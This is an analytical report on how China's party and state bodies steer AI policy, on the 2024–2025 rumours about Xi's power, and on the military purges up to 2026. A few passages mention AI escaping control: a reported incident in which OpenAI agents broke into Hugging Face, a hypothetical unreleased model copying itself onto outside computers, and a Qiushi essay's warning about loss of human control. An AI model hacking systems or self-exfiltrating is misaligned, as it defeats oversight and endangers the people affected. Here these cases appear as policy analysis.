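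Chinese officials may not know which model is answering users' queries. In September 2026 the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had passed queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. The regulator had to investigate this even though some of DeepSeek's staff already needed permission to leave the country. The outcome is not yet public.

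## Who has steered Chinese AI policy from 2017 to 2026

The agencies that investigated Didi and blocked the sale of Manus also write China's AI policy. The science ministry led this work from 2017 and the internet regulator from about 2020. Since 2023 the regulator has shared the lead with the state planning agency. Xi Jinping has given general directions, while these agencies and other ministries have issued almost all the regulations. In his guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes the bodies above them as very important for political direction and approval but seldom involved in the details. He warns that outsiders have to guess at much of the infighting.

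### The science ministry's plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, then headed by Premier Li Keqiang, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Sheehan thinks the science ministry was probably its main author. The ministry led the effort to carry it out, setting up advisory committees and directing money to research and practical uses. Some of the money came from existing state-run venture capital funds. According to Singer and Sheehan, officials founded an average of 238 of these funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan redirected them towards AI. Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 per cent in 2016, though the plan came out too late in the year to explain all the rise.

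Xi took up AI at a Politburo study session in 2018. At these sessions an expert lectures to the Politburo, and the general secretary then tells the members his preferences, which reach the bureaucracy through the official press report. Two contributors to Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, point out that safe, reliable and controllable AI was already a stated aim at the 2018 session.

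The plan came before the study session, which suggests that the ministry and the cabinet supplied the policy and Xi then put his authority behind it. But he may have approved the plan privately before it appeared.

### The internet regulator and the shock of ChatGPT

During the crackdown on technology platforms, the Cyberspace Administration of China extended its work from online content to AI. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms and then on deepfakes, the latter taking effect in January 2023. It also made companies register their algorithms. The regulator is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi then chaired, so it had close access to him. No published document shows him shaping the text of its AI rules.

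In 2023, people well below the Politburo changed an important AI policy within three months. In April, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the regulator published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars held round tables and published proposed changes. Baidu, which had released a chatbot in March, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The timing helped the critics, because the economy was weak and the leadership had just discovered how far Chinese AI lagged behind American AI.

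Around the same time, the top leaders apparently told the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs leads a working group of ministries, but he could not confirm it. The best public evidence of the agency's role is the order of signatures on regulations, which in China reflects a ministry's influence and affects budgets and careers. Since mid-2023 the agency has signed key AI regulations second, after the internet regulator. Outsiders do not know whether Xi, the premier or the whole Standing Committee gave it the job.

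### Ding Xuexiang's science commission

In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission. It replaced four leading groups, the most important of which the premier had chaired, so science policy moved from the government to the Party. Cheung lists its main tasks:

- discussing national strategies and plans for science and technology
- choosing the country's strategic research tasks and major projects
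- coordinating the national laboratories and joint civilian and military research.

The science ministry serves as the commission's office, which the minister, Yin Hejun, directs. Cheung expects the ministry to draft the strategies, the commission to settle disputes between agencies, and the Politburo Standing Committee to approve the result.

The commission is secretive. The authorities did not announce its first meeting. In January 2024 a report by a department of the Beijing city government mentioned that the commission had already held three plenary sessions. Asia Society's *Technology* (2023), a guide to the bodies in this field, could not name the commission's head or any of its members. Xinhua did not identify Ding Xuexiang as the head until June 2024, fifteen months after the commission was created. Besides Ding and Yin, Cheung can name only one member, the minister of natural resources.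 Yin has said that the commission approved several major national projects, but when Cheung wrote, the authorities had announced only one, on deep-earth minerals.

Ding trained as a materials scientist and spent about two decades at a research institute in Shanghai before becoming an official. He later served as Xi's chief of staff. His commission probably matters a great deal for long-term research but much less for the rules AI companies follow day to day. Since 2023 the science ministry has had little part in domestic AI regulation. It had started the push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry led work on the final regulation in 2025.

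### Which leader oversees which agency

| Body | Leader with most influence over it | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission and science ministry | Ding Xuexiang | Research strategy, national projects, advice to top leaders |
| National Development and Reform Commission | He Lifeng, a vice-premier who used to run it; Ding formally oversees it | Coordinating ministries, spreading AI through the economy, computing power and data |
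| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier | Industrial uses, technical standards, testing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | Binding rules, registration and testing of models before release |
| Central National Security Commission | Xi | National security strategy; little public about its AI work |
| Central Military Commission | Xi | Military research and use |

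Cai Qi has replaced Xi as chair of the cyberspace commission, but the change became public only in 2024, and many accounts still list the post among Xi's. Sheehan, the source for most of this, calls the regulator's link to Cai "a quite direct line to real power".

The industry ministry does much of the technical work. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to a vice-minister quoted in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026), and the authorities were organising AI ethics reviews in several cities. The internet regulator has its own standards body, whose work now goes well beyond political content. In 2025 that body and a cybersecurity centre under the regulator published a list of AI risks that included loss of human control. The standards body is now turning the list into technical standards.

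Nobody below the Standing Committee has authority over the whole field under this arrangement. Suppose the regulator wants to hold back a new model that the planning agency wants in factories. The premier can instruct the planning agency, but the regulator answers to a Party commission under Cai. Ding has influence over the planning agency but no publicly known influence over the regulator. If the regulator and the planning agency cannot agree, the question has to go to the Standing Committee or to Xi. A leader who wanted to make himself indispensable might design such a system, but ordinary bureaucratic growth could also produce it.

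### From Xi's speech to the industry ministry's meeting

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a professor known for his work on computer vision and self-driving cars, gave the lecture, and then Xi spoke. On 3 June the industry minister, Li Lecheng, met his ministry's leaders to act on what he called Xi's "important instructions". The table compares Xi's remarks, from the official report translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, with the account of the ministry's meeting in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025).

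| Subject | Xi, April | Industry ministry, June | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Master high-end chips and basic software | More computing power, better integration of software and hardware, industrial datasets | Which chips, from whom and by when |
| Uses | Combine AI with industry and upgrade older sectors | Put large models into manufacturing faster, develop companies that supply AI services | Which factories, and who pays |
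| Companies | Let companies lead innovation, together with universities and users | Support specialised AI companies and open-source platforms | Which companies qualify |
| Money | Use tax policy, state purchasing and access to facilities | Improve tax and fiscal incentives, guide capital towards AI | How much |
| Safety | Speed up laws; build monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Detection of deepfakes, ethics rules, oversight of technological risks | Who declares an emergency, and what happens then |

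Xi chose the subjects, and the ministry chose work within them that suited it. Helen Toner, a specialist on AI policy, notes in Webster and Loke's *Forum* that the report of Xi's remarks never mentioned generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence. The ministry nevertheless put large models at the centre of its plan, and it also concentrated on manufacturing, the sector it supervises.

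The instruction on safety lost the most between Xi's speech and the ministry's measures. Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks but gave no example. Chinese leaders had not used that word about AI before, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou in the same collection. The ministry's measures covered familiar problems such as deepfakes, and Johnson's account mentions no procedure for an emergency. Officials could have cited Xi's speech to support either preparing for a model escaping human control or treating deepfakes as the main problem.

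Specialists drew quite different conclusions from the same texts. Johnson sees a state mobilisation in which companies such as DeepSeek must serve the Party's goals to get support. Kristy Loke thinks Xi confirmed an approach in which the state provides support but leaves breakthroughs to the market, without handpicking a few champions to build general AI. Ministries have a good deal of power when the instructions they apply can be read either way.

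### How the provinces responded to "AI Plus"

The "AI Plus" campaign, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, shows how policy is carried out below the top leadership. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme" because it signalled the leaders' ambitions without giving any ministry a specific job. Local governments responded by setting their own targets. Liaoning, a province with a lot of heavy industry, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, built around its two largest cities.

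In July 2025 Xi complained about this kind of enthusiasm at a conference on cities. He said officials proposing new projects always came up with the same few ideas, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing them. The remark comes from a Jamestown Foundation article that JumpCrisscross quotes in *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism*. Provincial officials were doing roughly what they believed he wanted, and he had to ask them in public to be more selective.

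The State Council published a full AI Plus plan that August and put the planning agency in charge of carrying it out. Like the 2017 plan, it came from the cabinet rather than from one of Xi's commissions. More than a year later, the agency was still working out the details for key industries, according to *NDRC to Improve the AI Plus Policy System* (*Securities Times*, 2026).

### Why Xi gave the science commission to Ding

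Ding's appointment could mean that Xi felt secure enough to delegate. Neil Thomas, a specialist on Chinese elite politics, took this view when the news came out, as Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Other appointments at the time support this view. Cai took over the cyberspace commission from Xi, and Premier Li Qiang took the new Central Finance Commission. Ding, Cai and Li had all worked for Xi earlier in their careers. If Xi had feared them, he would probably not have given them three important bodies in about a year.

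On the other reading, the Party was returning to the division of labour it had under Hu Jintao. Ding already oversaw science as executive vice-premier, so the post fits his government job. The commission has a large permanent office and met about once a quarter in its first months. More than ten provinces had set up matching commissions by mid-2024. This structure could outlast both Ding and Xi.

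The evidence favours the view that Xi has delegated control of the commission to Ding. Ding owes his rise largely to Xi, and nothing suggests that he could keep the commission if Xi wanted it back. Hu, by contrast, could not easily dismiss Jiang Zemin's allies. Cheung concludes that Xi still has the final say, since the commission reports to him directly or through bodies he heads. After the commission's first meeting, a department of the science ministry told its staff to study the "spirit" of the meeting together with Xi's guidance on science.

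Ding's public statements are cautious. In October 2026 he discussed AI with foreign executives and business school deans, including Tim Cook of Apple. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that he spoke of "promoting shared prosperity and safeguarding common security", which closely follows a phrase from Xi's speech in July. He may be more independent in private.

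The next change of government should provide better evidence. If Ding moves to another job and the next executive vice-premier automatically takes over the commission, the post will look like part of an institutional division of labour. If the post goes to whichever official Xi trusts most, or back to Xi, Thomas's reading will look stronger. Ding is also mentioned as a possible heir, which gives him a further reason to be careful.

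### Xi's 2026 speech and the delayed AI law

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person since the event began in 2018, according to Ma's *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises what he called for: open-source development and cooperation, AI that always stays under human control, respect for different cultures and a larger role for the United Nations. He also objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security, an obvious reference to American export controls. Most of the speech concerned other governments, and it gave Chinese agencies few new tasks.

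China still has no general AI law. Officials discussed one during the crackdown but put it off after ChatGPT appeared. Xi asked for faster work on AI laws and regulations in April 2025. On 31 July 2026, two weeks after Xi's Shanghai speech, the planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI Law, as IT Home reported in *NDRC Will Speed Up the AI Law* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, made a similar promise.

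Wang said safety standards would cover the whole life of an AI system, and developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" where they could try out products under lighter rules. According to Sina Finance (2026), he also said that Chinese models had recently helped deal with an international security incident, and he used this to argue for closer cooperation between countries. The next day Caixin confirmed that no single national AI law existed.

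Eighteen months after Xi's request, a deputy department head was still announcing that work would speed up. Xi had asked for laws and regulations in general, and lower-level rules had appeared in the meantime. Either he considered a comprehensive law a priority and the agencies were slow to deliver it, or he did not and they were free to take their time. Both explanations fit a leader who does not follow the drafting closely.

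### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* by jacquesthibs (2026).

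The warning is a single sentence, which follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the danger of autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international rule-making and American export controls. It does not propose slowing AI development, and it suggests governments start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and public health.

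*Qiushi* had moved towards this position in steps. On 24 July, a week after Xi's speech, its website published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the Hugging Face platform that month. The commentary mostly quoted foreigners on the danger, including the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, on the sceptical side, the AI researcher Yann LeCun. By November the printed journal carried the warning in its author's own words. The website repeated the whole passage on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so nobody in authority seems to have objected to it.

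Editors of the Central Committee's journal would be unlikely to print such a sentence if they thought the leadership would reject it. But the byline, which may be a pen name, lists no post, so no ministry or leader has to answer for it. The essay calls Xi's July speech the "fundamental" guide to the subject and builds its proposals around his four points. It does not attribute the warning about human survival to him, and Xinhua's summary of the speech contains nothing so strong.

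This suggests that Party writers may go further than Xi on a question he has discussed only in general terms, as long as they invoke his authority. The idea probably came from specialists, since the internet regulator's experts had listed loss of control as a risk in 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had also reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic described. If Xi himself said that AI could threaten human survival, by contrast, every ministry would have to study his statement and show that it was acting on it.

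Diplomacy may have influenced the essay's timing. Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay appeared, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Who could start a secret project or stop a dangerous model

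No public source identifies who would decide to build a very powerful AI system in secret. Ding's commission could propose such a project, since it chooses national research projects and has approved some without announcing them. The military has its own body for defence technology, the 995 Leading Small Group under the Central Military Commission, which dates back to a weapons programme begun after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A third body, the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, handles technology with civilian and military uses.

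Xi chairs the Central Military Commission and the fusion commission, and Ding reports to him. A project that needed engineers from private companies, state money and guarded military sites would involve all three bodies, so it could hardly go ahead without Xi's consent. It is not known whether he would start it himself or choose among options prepared by others, as Mao did with the test dates in 1964.

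It is even less clear who could stop a dangerous model. The internet regulator tests models before companies release them to the public, and it can take a service offline, as it did with Didi's app. But the generative AI rules of 2023 do not cover systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. If engineers at a company in Hangzhou found that an unreleased model had copied itself onto computers outside the laboratory, they could call the city police, the provincial government, the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the Ministry of State Security, which takes part in testing models for cyber risks. Each of these might be able to shut down the company's machines. But Xi has told the whole bureaucracy to accelerate this work, so an official would probably ask a superior before halting it.

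Foreign governments face the same uncertainty. In September 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, ifeng reports. Before that, Sheehan had thought the planning agency was a logical choice to lead a broader AI dialogue with Washington, and the foreign ministry a strong possibility. He thought the internet regulator knew most about testing models but had little experience talking to foreign officials.

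An order to stop would come too late for models that developers have already published, because neither Xi nor any Chinese agency can recall the copies that run on other people's computers. In a November 2025 study cited by ifeng, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that Chinese open models had made up 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the previous year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American models. Developers around the world have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

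## The 2024 and 2025 rumours that Xi was losing power

Between July 2024 and October 2025, YouTube channels, newspapers and some think-tank analysts reported that Xi Jinping was gravely ill, had lost control of the army or was about to resign. In December 2026 he still led the Party, the army and the state. The rumours were wrong on their main point, but some people who dismissed them also made mistakes.

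Both sides were working in a field with a poor record. Frederick Teiwes, a historian of the Party, has written that the leading Western accounts of its elite politics were badly wrong, mixed or impossible to verify for almost every period since 1949 (quoted in The China Project's *Lessons from the black box of Chinese politics*, 2023).

### The claims and the evidence for them

The first rumours were about Xi's health. During the Central Committee's plenum in July 2024, Jennifer Zeng, a journalist with a YouTube channel, reported that he had suffered a stroke. The search engine Baidu blocked the word "stroke", which made the story look more credible. People shared a months-old photograph of Xi grimacing as proof. Others said that the folds of his ears looked wrong during his visit to the Vietnamese embassy on 20 July, and that a body double had stood in for him. According to Radio Free Asia's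 *Media Watch*, fact-checkers found no sign of AI editing in the footage, and the folds looked different depending on the angle and the light. Wang notes in *MISLEADING* that Zeng had also spread a false story of a coup in 2022.

Between July and December 2024, the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published several articles praising collective leadership, which seemed to be better evidence that Xi was losing power. One said that Party leadership was not the leadership of "one or two people". Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Factions and the Erosion of Xi’s Power Over the Military* interpreted the articles as partly a rebuke to Xi, and linked most of their writers to organisations with past ties to General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

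SinoInsider's *Analyzing recent speculation about Xi’s political status* gives a simpler explanation for the December articles. The units that wrote them were probably reporting that they had studied a handbook on "democratic centralism", the Leninist rule that members may debate a decision beforehand but must then obey it. The commission's political department had sent the handbook to the whole army in June 2024, before the rumours began, and the articles appeared on page eight, a section for contributions from ordinary units. One article came from the commission's own reform office, which is not an ordinary unit, but the Carnegie Endowment (2016) had already found the same praise in the documents of the plenum that named Xi the core.

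In 2025 attention turned to Xi's absences. He was out of public view from 21 May to 5 June, and in July he sent Premier Li Qiang in his place to the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in Rio de Janeiro. The Lowy Institute's *China coup* countered that Xi had already made three foreign trips that year, about as many as usual.

On 30 June, the Politburo reviewed its regulation on the central commissions. The regulation covered a whole class of bodies, most of which had existed for years, but many people online took the review for the creation of a new centre of power. Even Hungarian Conservative's *Is Xi Jinping on His Way Out?*, which rejected the rumours, said that Xi had announced a new "Central Party Decision-Making and Coordination Body".

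In the boldest version of the rumours, as Chinascope summarises it, Zhang had taken control of the army, perhaps as early as July 2024. In some versions, retired leaders including Hu Jintao were working together to remove Xi. Ajirotutu and colleagues found this hard to believe, because the men named were all over 80 and had no obvious hold over the army or the police.

### Which signals are hard to fake

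Outsiders study what the Party publishes and who turns up at its events. A signal is most useful when it is hard to fake. The Party can easily drop a slogan from a press report, but faking a general's arrest would mean losing his service. The table ranks the common signals by how hard they are to fake. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often these signals mislead, so the last column relies on cases since 2022.

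| Signal | Cost of faking it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals, arrests and appointments | High | Reliable about who fell, often misread as to why |
| Unexplained absence of a senior official | Fairly high if it lasts for months | Often right, with false alarms |
| Order of names and seating | Moderate, because other officials notice | Rarely changes, so gives little warning |
| Frequency of mentions in the press | Low | Fell for Xi in 2025 without a visible loss of power |
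| Short absence of Xi himself | Low | Wrong in 2022, 2024 and 2025 |
| Set phrases | Very low | Wrong repeatedly |
| Stories from unnamed insiders | None | Wrong on every predicted resignation |

A missed public appearance is weaker evidence of a fall from power for Xi than for his subordinates, because an official under arrest cannot attend an event, but Xi can skip one because he is tired. In September 2022 he dropped out of sight after a trip to Uzbekistan, and rumours of house arrest spread around the world. ChinaTalk concludes that he was probably in COVID-19 quarantine. General He Weidong, by contrast, vanished in March 2025, and the Party expelled him that October. Late in 2025, observers correctly concluded that Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member, had fallen when his name was missing from a ceremonial wreath (Nye 2026, *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*).

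Even so, a single missed event proves little. In December 2024, after four senior officers missed a promotion ceremony, commentators predicted their downfall. SinoInsider objected that only 18 of the 67 serving generals had attended. The objection was sound, but within a year the Party had expelled three of the four. It had also expelled Wang Houbin, the missile force commander, whose attendance SinoInsider had taken as a good sign for him.

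At a Politburo meeting that same month, Zhang sat in his usual place in the outermost row, which gave no hint of his later fall. SinoInsider took the seating as evidence that he had not seized control of the military commission. After a parade in September 2025, Asia Economy's *Rumors of Xi Jinping's Ouster Subside After Military Parade* reported that Xi still appeared to be in power.

The China Media Project found that Xi appeared in 157 front-page headlines of the *People's Daily* between April and late June 2025, down from 177 a year earlier. It expected the gap to close within days, but it did not. The project later reported that over the full year his headlines fell by 21 per cent and his pictures by 19 per cent, although he still had more than three times as many headlines as Li Qiang.

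Fewer foreign trips may explain much of the drop, because the newspaper runs a separate front-page article for each foreign leader Xi meets at a summit, which it does not do for other Chinese leaders. According to China Media Project's *Visualizing Power in China's Press* (2025), the newspaper ran three pictures of Li's trip to Rio, compared with nine of Xi's trip to the previous BRICS summit.

Set phrases are the weakest of the official signals about Xi's power. SinoInsider (2025) notes that the rumour-watchers would have to count it as a defeat for Xi that the "Two Establishments" was left out of the Party constitution in 2022, although his power was arguably at its peak that year.

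Stories from unnamed insiders are easy to invent. Global Voices' *What overseas Chinese citizens make of Xi Jinping’s resignation rumours* (2022) recounts how, in May 2022, a YouTuber in Canada called Lao Deng cited an anonymous security official for the claim that Xi had agreed to let the premier handle the country's crises. In June 2025, Lao Deng was spreading new stories about Xi's allies. Yaita Akio, a former Beijing correspondent for a Japanese newspaper, says real news from inside the Party usually leaks in vague fragments, so a complete and detailed account should arouse suspicion.

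### How much the June 2025 regulation should change anyone's mind

Xi's colleagues may have written the regulation to restrain the commissions through which he governs, which would suggest he was weakening. Or Xi may have wanted rules for the people now running commissions on his behalf, which would suggest he was delegating from a strong position. On the day the news came out, Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, leaned towards the second explanation and thought the rules were probably another way for Xi to get his decisions carried out.

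The sensible way to compare the two is to ask how probable the regulation would be under each:

odds of weakness afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the regulation if Xi is weakening ÷ probability if he is strong)

The numbers have to be guesses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Power, Policy and Party Control* notes that reports of a challenge to Xi appear nearly every summer, and none has yet led to his removal. A starting chance of one in ten (odds of 1 to 9) that he was seriously weakening is therefore on the high side.

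Colleagues who wanted to restrain Xi might have passed such a regulation, but they could also have taken a commission away from him or blocked his appointments. A secure Xi also had reasons to issue it, since he likes written rules and had handed several commissions to other leaders. If the chance of the regulation in a given year was 12 per cent with colleagues restraining Xi and 10 per cent with Xi secure, it was 1.2 times as likely in the first case. The odds that Xi is weakening would then rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, or from a 10 per cent chance to about 12 per cent.

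The official report's instruction that the commissions avoid taking over the functions of others sounds like criticism of Xi if he runs them all. Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations* initially said he headed all ten of the bodies probably covered, but later corrected this to half. Xi may therefore have been warning the colleagues who run the rest.

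The report also left out both Xi's title of "core" and his ideology. Only two of the other 27 Politburo reports since the 2022 congress had done that, and both dealt with fairly routine matters. Two days later the title was back on the front page of the *People's Daily*. A reader who thinks all this evidence is twice as likely if Xi was weak as if he was not would put the probability that he was weak at 18 per cent.

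The evidence would make weakness and strength equally likely only if it were nine times as probable when Xi was weakening as when he was strong. A rule letting other Politburo members call a meeting without him might be strong enough evidence, because a secure leader would have little reason to accept it.

### Which predictions failed

Several of the rumours came with dates:

- A Chinese-language outlet run by Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Party has banned, reported that Xi would resign as general secretary at the leaders' summer retreat in August 2024. He did not.
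- Gregory Copley, president of the International Strategic Studies Association, said in mid-2025 that Xi "basically has no more power" and that a new leader would start to emerge in August or November. Nobody did.
- Others expected Xi to step down at the plenum of October 2025. He remained supreme leader, as Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* reported, and Chatham House's *China’s leaders’ meeting confirms Xi’s authority* (2025) judged that he came out of it with his authority confirmed.

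The claim that Zhang Youxia commanded the army was the most clearly discredited, since the authorities announced in January 2026 that he was under investigation. New rumours of a coup followed within days, according to IntelliNews' *Questions mount as China scrambles to quash coup rumours* (2026).

Asia Sentinel's *Analysts Speculate Xi is Losing Power* reports a more cautious forecast from the China scholar Willy Lam, who expected Xi to stay on for several years but become more of a figurehead. His forecast is harder to test, because a figurehead would also chair meetings and appear in the newspapers. Zhang's fall counts against it, unless somebody other than Xi ordered the investigation, and there is no good evidence of that.

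The sceptics were right that Xi was not losing power, but they were too confident about the army. SinoInsider argued in early 2025 that unchanged propaganda undermined the idea of a struggle between Xi and Zhang. A year later Zhang was under investigation. This shows that steady propaganda is weak evidence of good relations between the two men, though it does not prove that they were already fighting in 2024.

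### Whether analysts should say less

In 2017 Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton argued in ChinaFile that most confident claims about Chinese elite politics rest on unstated assumptions. They imagined three men standing behind closed boxes. Two lift theirs, and the third grips his but does not move it. An observer cannot tell whether he is weak, the box is heavy, or he never meant to lift it. Analysts who call Hu Jintao weak because his reforms stalled have the same problem, since they do not know what he wanted or what stood in his way.

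Batke and Melton mainly criticised the belief that Xi was all-powerful. They warned that once analysts agree on a story, each new fact seems to confirm it. The purges are a good example. A commentator in the Washington Examiner's *Speculation swirls about Xi Jinping’s grip on power during secretive CCP meeting* asked why Xi would purge his own loyalists, and took the October 2025 dismissals as a reason to doubt his strength. The Lowy Institute's *Purging the generals confirms Xi’s absolute power* drew the opposite conclusion from Zhang's fall three months later.

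Analysts who say nothing until the evidence is good may miss a real change in Xi's position. Ajirotutu and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that Xi was still dominant, but they called it a failure of imagination not to consider that he might be in difficulty. The political analyst Damien Ma, in Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026), warns that a lack of visible evidence does not show that nothing is happening. He recommends watching personnel above other indicators.

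If Xi had been overthrown, someone else would have had to give orders to the army, the police and the newspapers, and the change would soon have shown. The lack of any such sign in 2025 was strong evidence against a coup. It was weaker evidence against a smaller loss of power, because if his colleagues had merely talked him out of a few appointments, the public record would probably look the same as it does now.

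### Why outsiders would learn late who commands an AI system

The better signals in this episode came from people losing their posts or disappearing, but control of an AI system could change hands without either happening. A general who takes over an army has to make himself known to thousands of officers, whereas an engineer could transfer the right to instruct the model from one leader's office to another's with perhaps a dozen people knowing.

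Outsiders are slow to learn even who holds the formal posts. They were slow to learn, for example, that Ding Xuexiang had a post at the science commission. The Party has never published a list of its central commissions, so the Jamestown Foundation's analysts took their list from an online encyclopaedia and compared it with an answer from DeepSeek's chatbot.

Foreign governments could probably detect a large secret project from its data centres, its chip purchases and the engineers who stopped publishing. They could not tell from this evidence whether Xi, Ding's commission or the army controlled the system. The story that Zhang ran the army circulated for about a year and a half before an official announcement disproved it. Foreign governments might likewise have no firm evidence of who commanded an AI system until a leader who thought he controlled it was arrested.

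## The purges of the army and the Politburo, 2023 to 2026

In January 2026 the authorities put General Zhang Youxia under investigation, which ended the rumour that he had taken over the army. His fall left the Central Military Commission with two of the seven members it had in 2022: Xi Jinping and General Zhang Shengmin, who runs the army's discipline investigations.

The purges are a good test of whether any Party organ can restrain Xi, because they reached the commission, the Politburo and the Central Committee, the three bodies best placed to do so. The Party has named the most senior people it expelled, with a few lines of accusation, but has not said who chose them or why. Every account of Xi's reasons is therefore an inference from who was removed, what they were officially accused of and who took their places.

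### How the military commission lost five members

The purge started in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In July 2023 Xi replaced its commander and its political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. That October the defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost his post after two months without a public appearance. In June 2024 the Politburo expelled Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, from the Party and accused both of taking bribes. Li had once run weapons purchasing for the whole army, and Wei had been the Rocket Force's first commander.

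The purges then reached the men who handled promotions. Admiral Miao Hua oversaw the army's political and organisational work until the defence ministry announced his suspension on 28 November 2024. ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's Purges Have Escalated. Here's Why They Are Unlikely to Stop* (2025) counts him as the third general in charge of that work whom Xi had purged. In October 2025 the Party expelled Miao, He Weidong and seven other senior officers. The Independent reported that a plenum confirmed the expulsions within a week and gave He Weidong's post to Zhang Shengmin.

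| Member of the commission in 2022 | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, later expelled |
| He Weidong | Second vice-chairman | Expelled October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Dismissed October 2023, expelled June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, later expelled |
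| Miao Hua | Political work and personnel | Suspended November 2024, expelled October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Discipline | Vice-chairman since October 2025, in the Politburo since October 2026 |

Many less senior officers were purged too. *The Inevitability of Chinese Military Purges* (Pierce, 2026) puts the number of senior military leaders removed since 2022 at more than 100. Nine officers were purged in a single week in March 2026.

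*Another Politburo member goes down* (Bishop, 2026) lists four members of the 2022 Politburo who have fallen from power: He Weidong, Zhang Youxia, the former Xinjiang Party secretary Ma Xingrui and, since 24 November 2026, Chen Jining of Shanghai.

### The plenum of October 2026

The Central Committee held its fifth plenum from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. The fourth plenum, a year earlier, drew 168 full members and 147 alternates, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fourth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2025).

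The 2022 Congress elected 205 full members, so the 2026 plenum was 43 short. More than 43 of the original members must have been absent, since alternates had moved up to fill some of the seats. Some of the absent may have been ill or have died, rather than being in disgrace.

The plenum confirmed 33 expulsions, a record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). Caixin counted 24 full members and nine alternates among those expelled. Only ten alternates became full members, which apparently left 14 seats empty. The *South China Morning Post* keeps a wider count of full members whom the authorities have investigated or stripped of seats in the legislature, which stood at 35 according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE.

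The expulsions followed regular procedure, and they show how little protection a seat on these bodies gives. According to the full Chinese text of the communiqué, the Politburo had already decided all 33 expulsions, and the plenum confirmed them after approving two reports. The discipline commission's report covered 18 people, one of whom lost his Party posts but kept his membership. The Central Military Commission's report covered 16 people, including Zhang Youxia, its former senior vice-chairman. By then the military commission's only remaining members were Xi and the army's chief investigator.

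Central Committee members could in theory have voted against the expulsions, but they would have been defending people the Politburo had already expelled, in front of the general secretary who chairs the Politburo. The Party did not publish a vote count.

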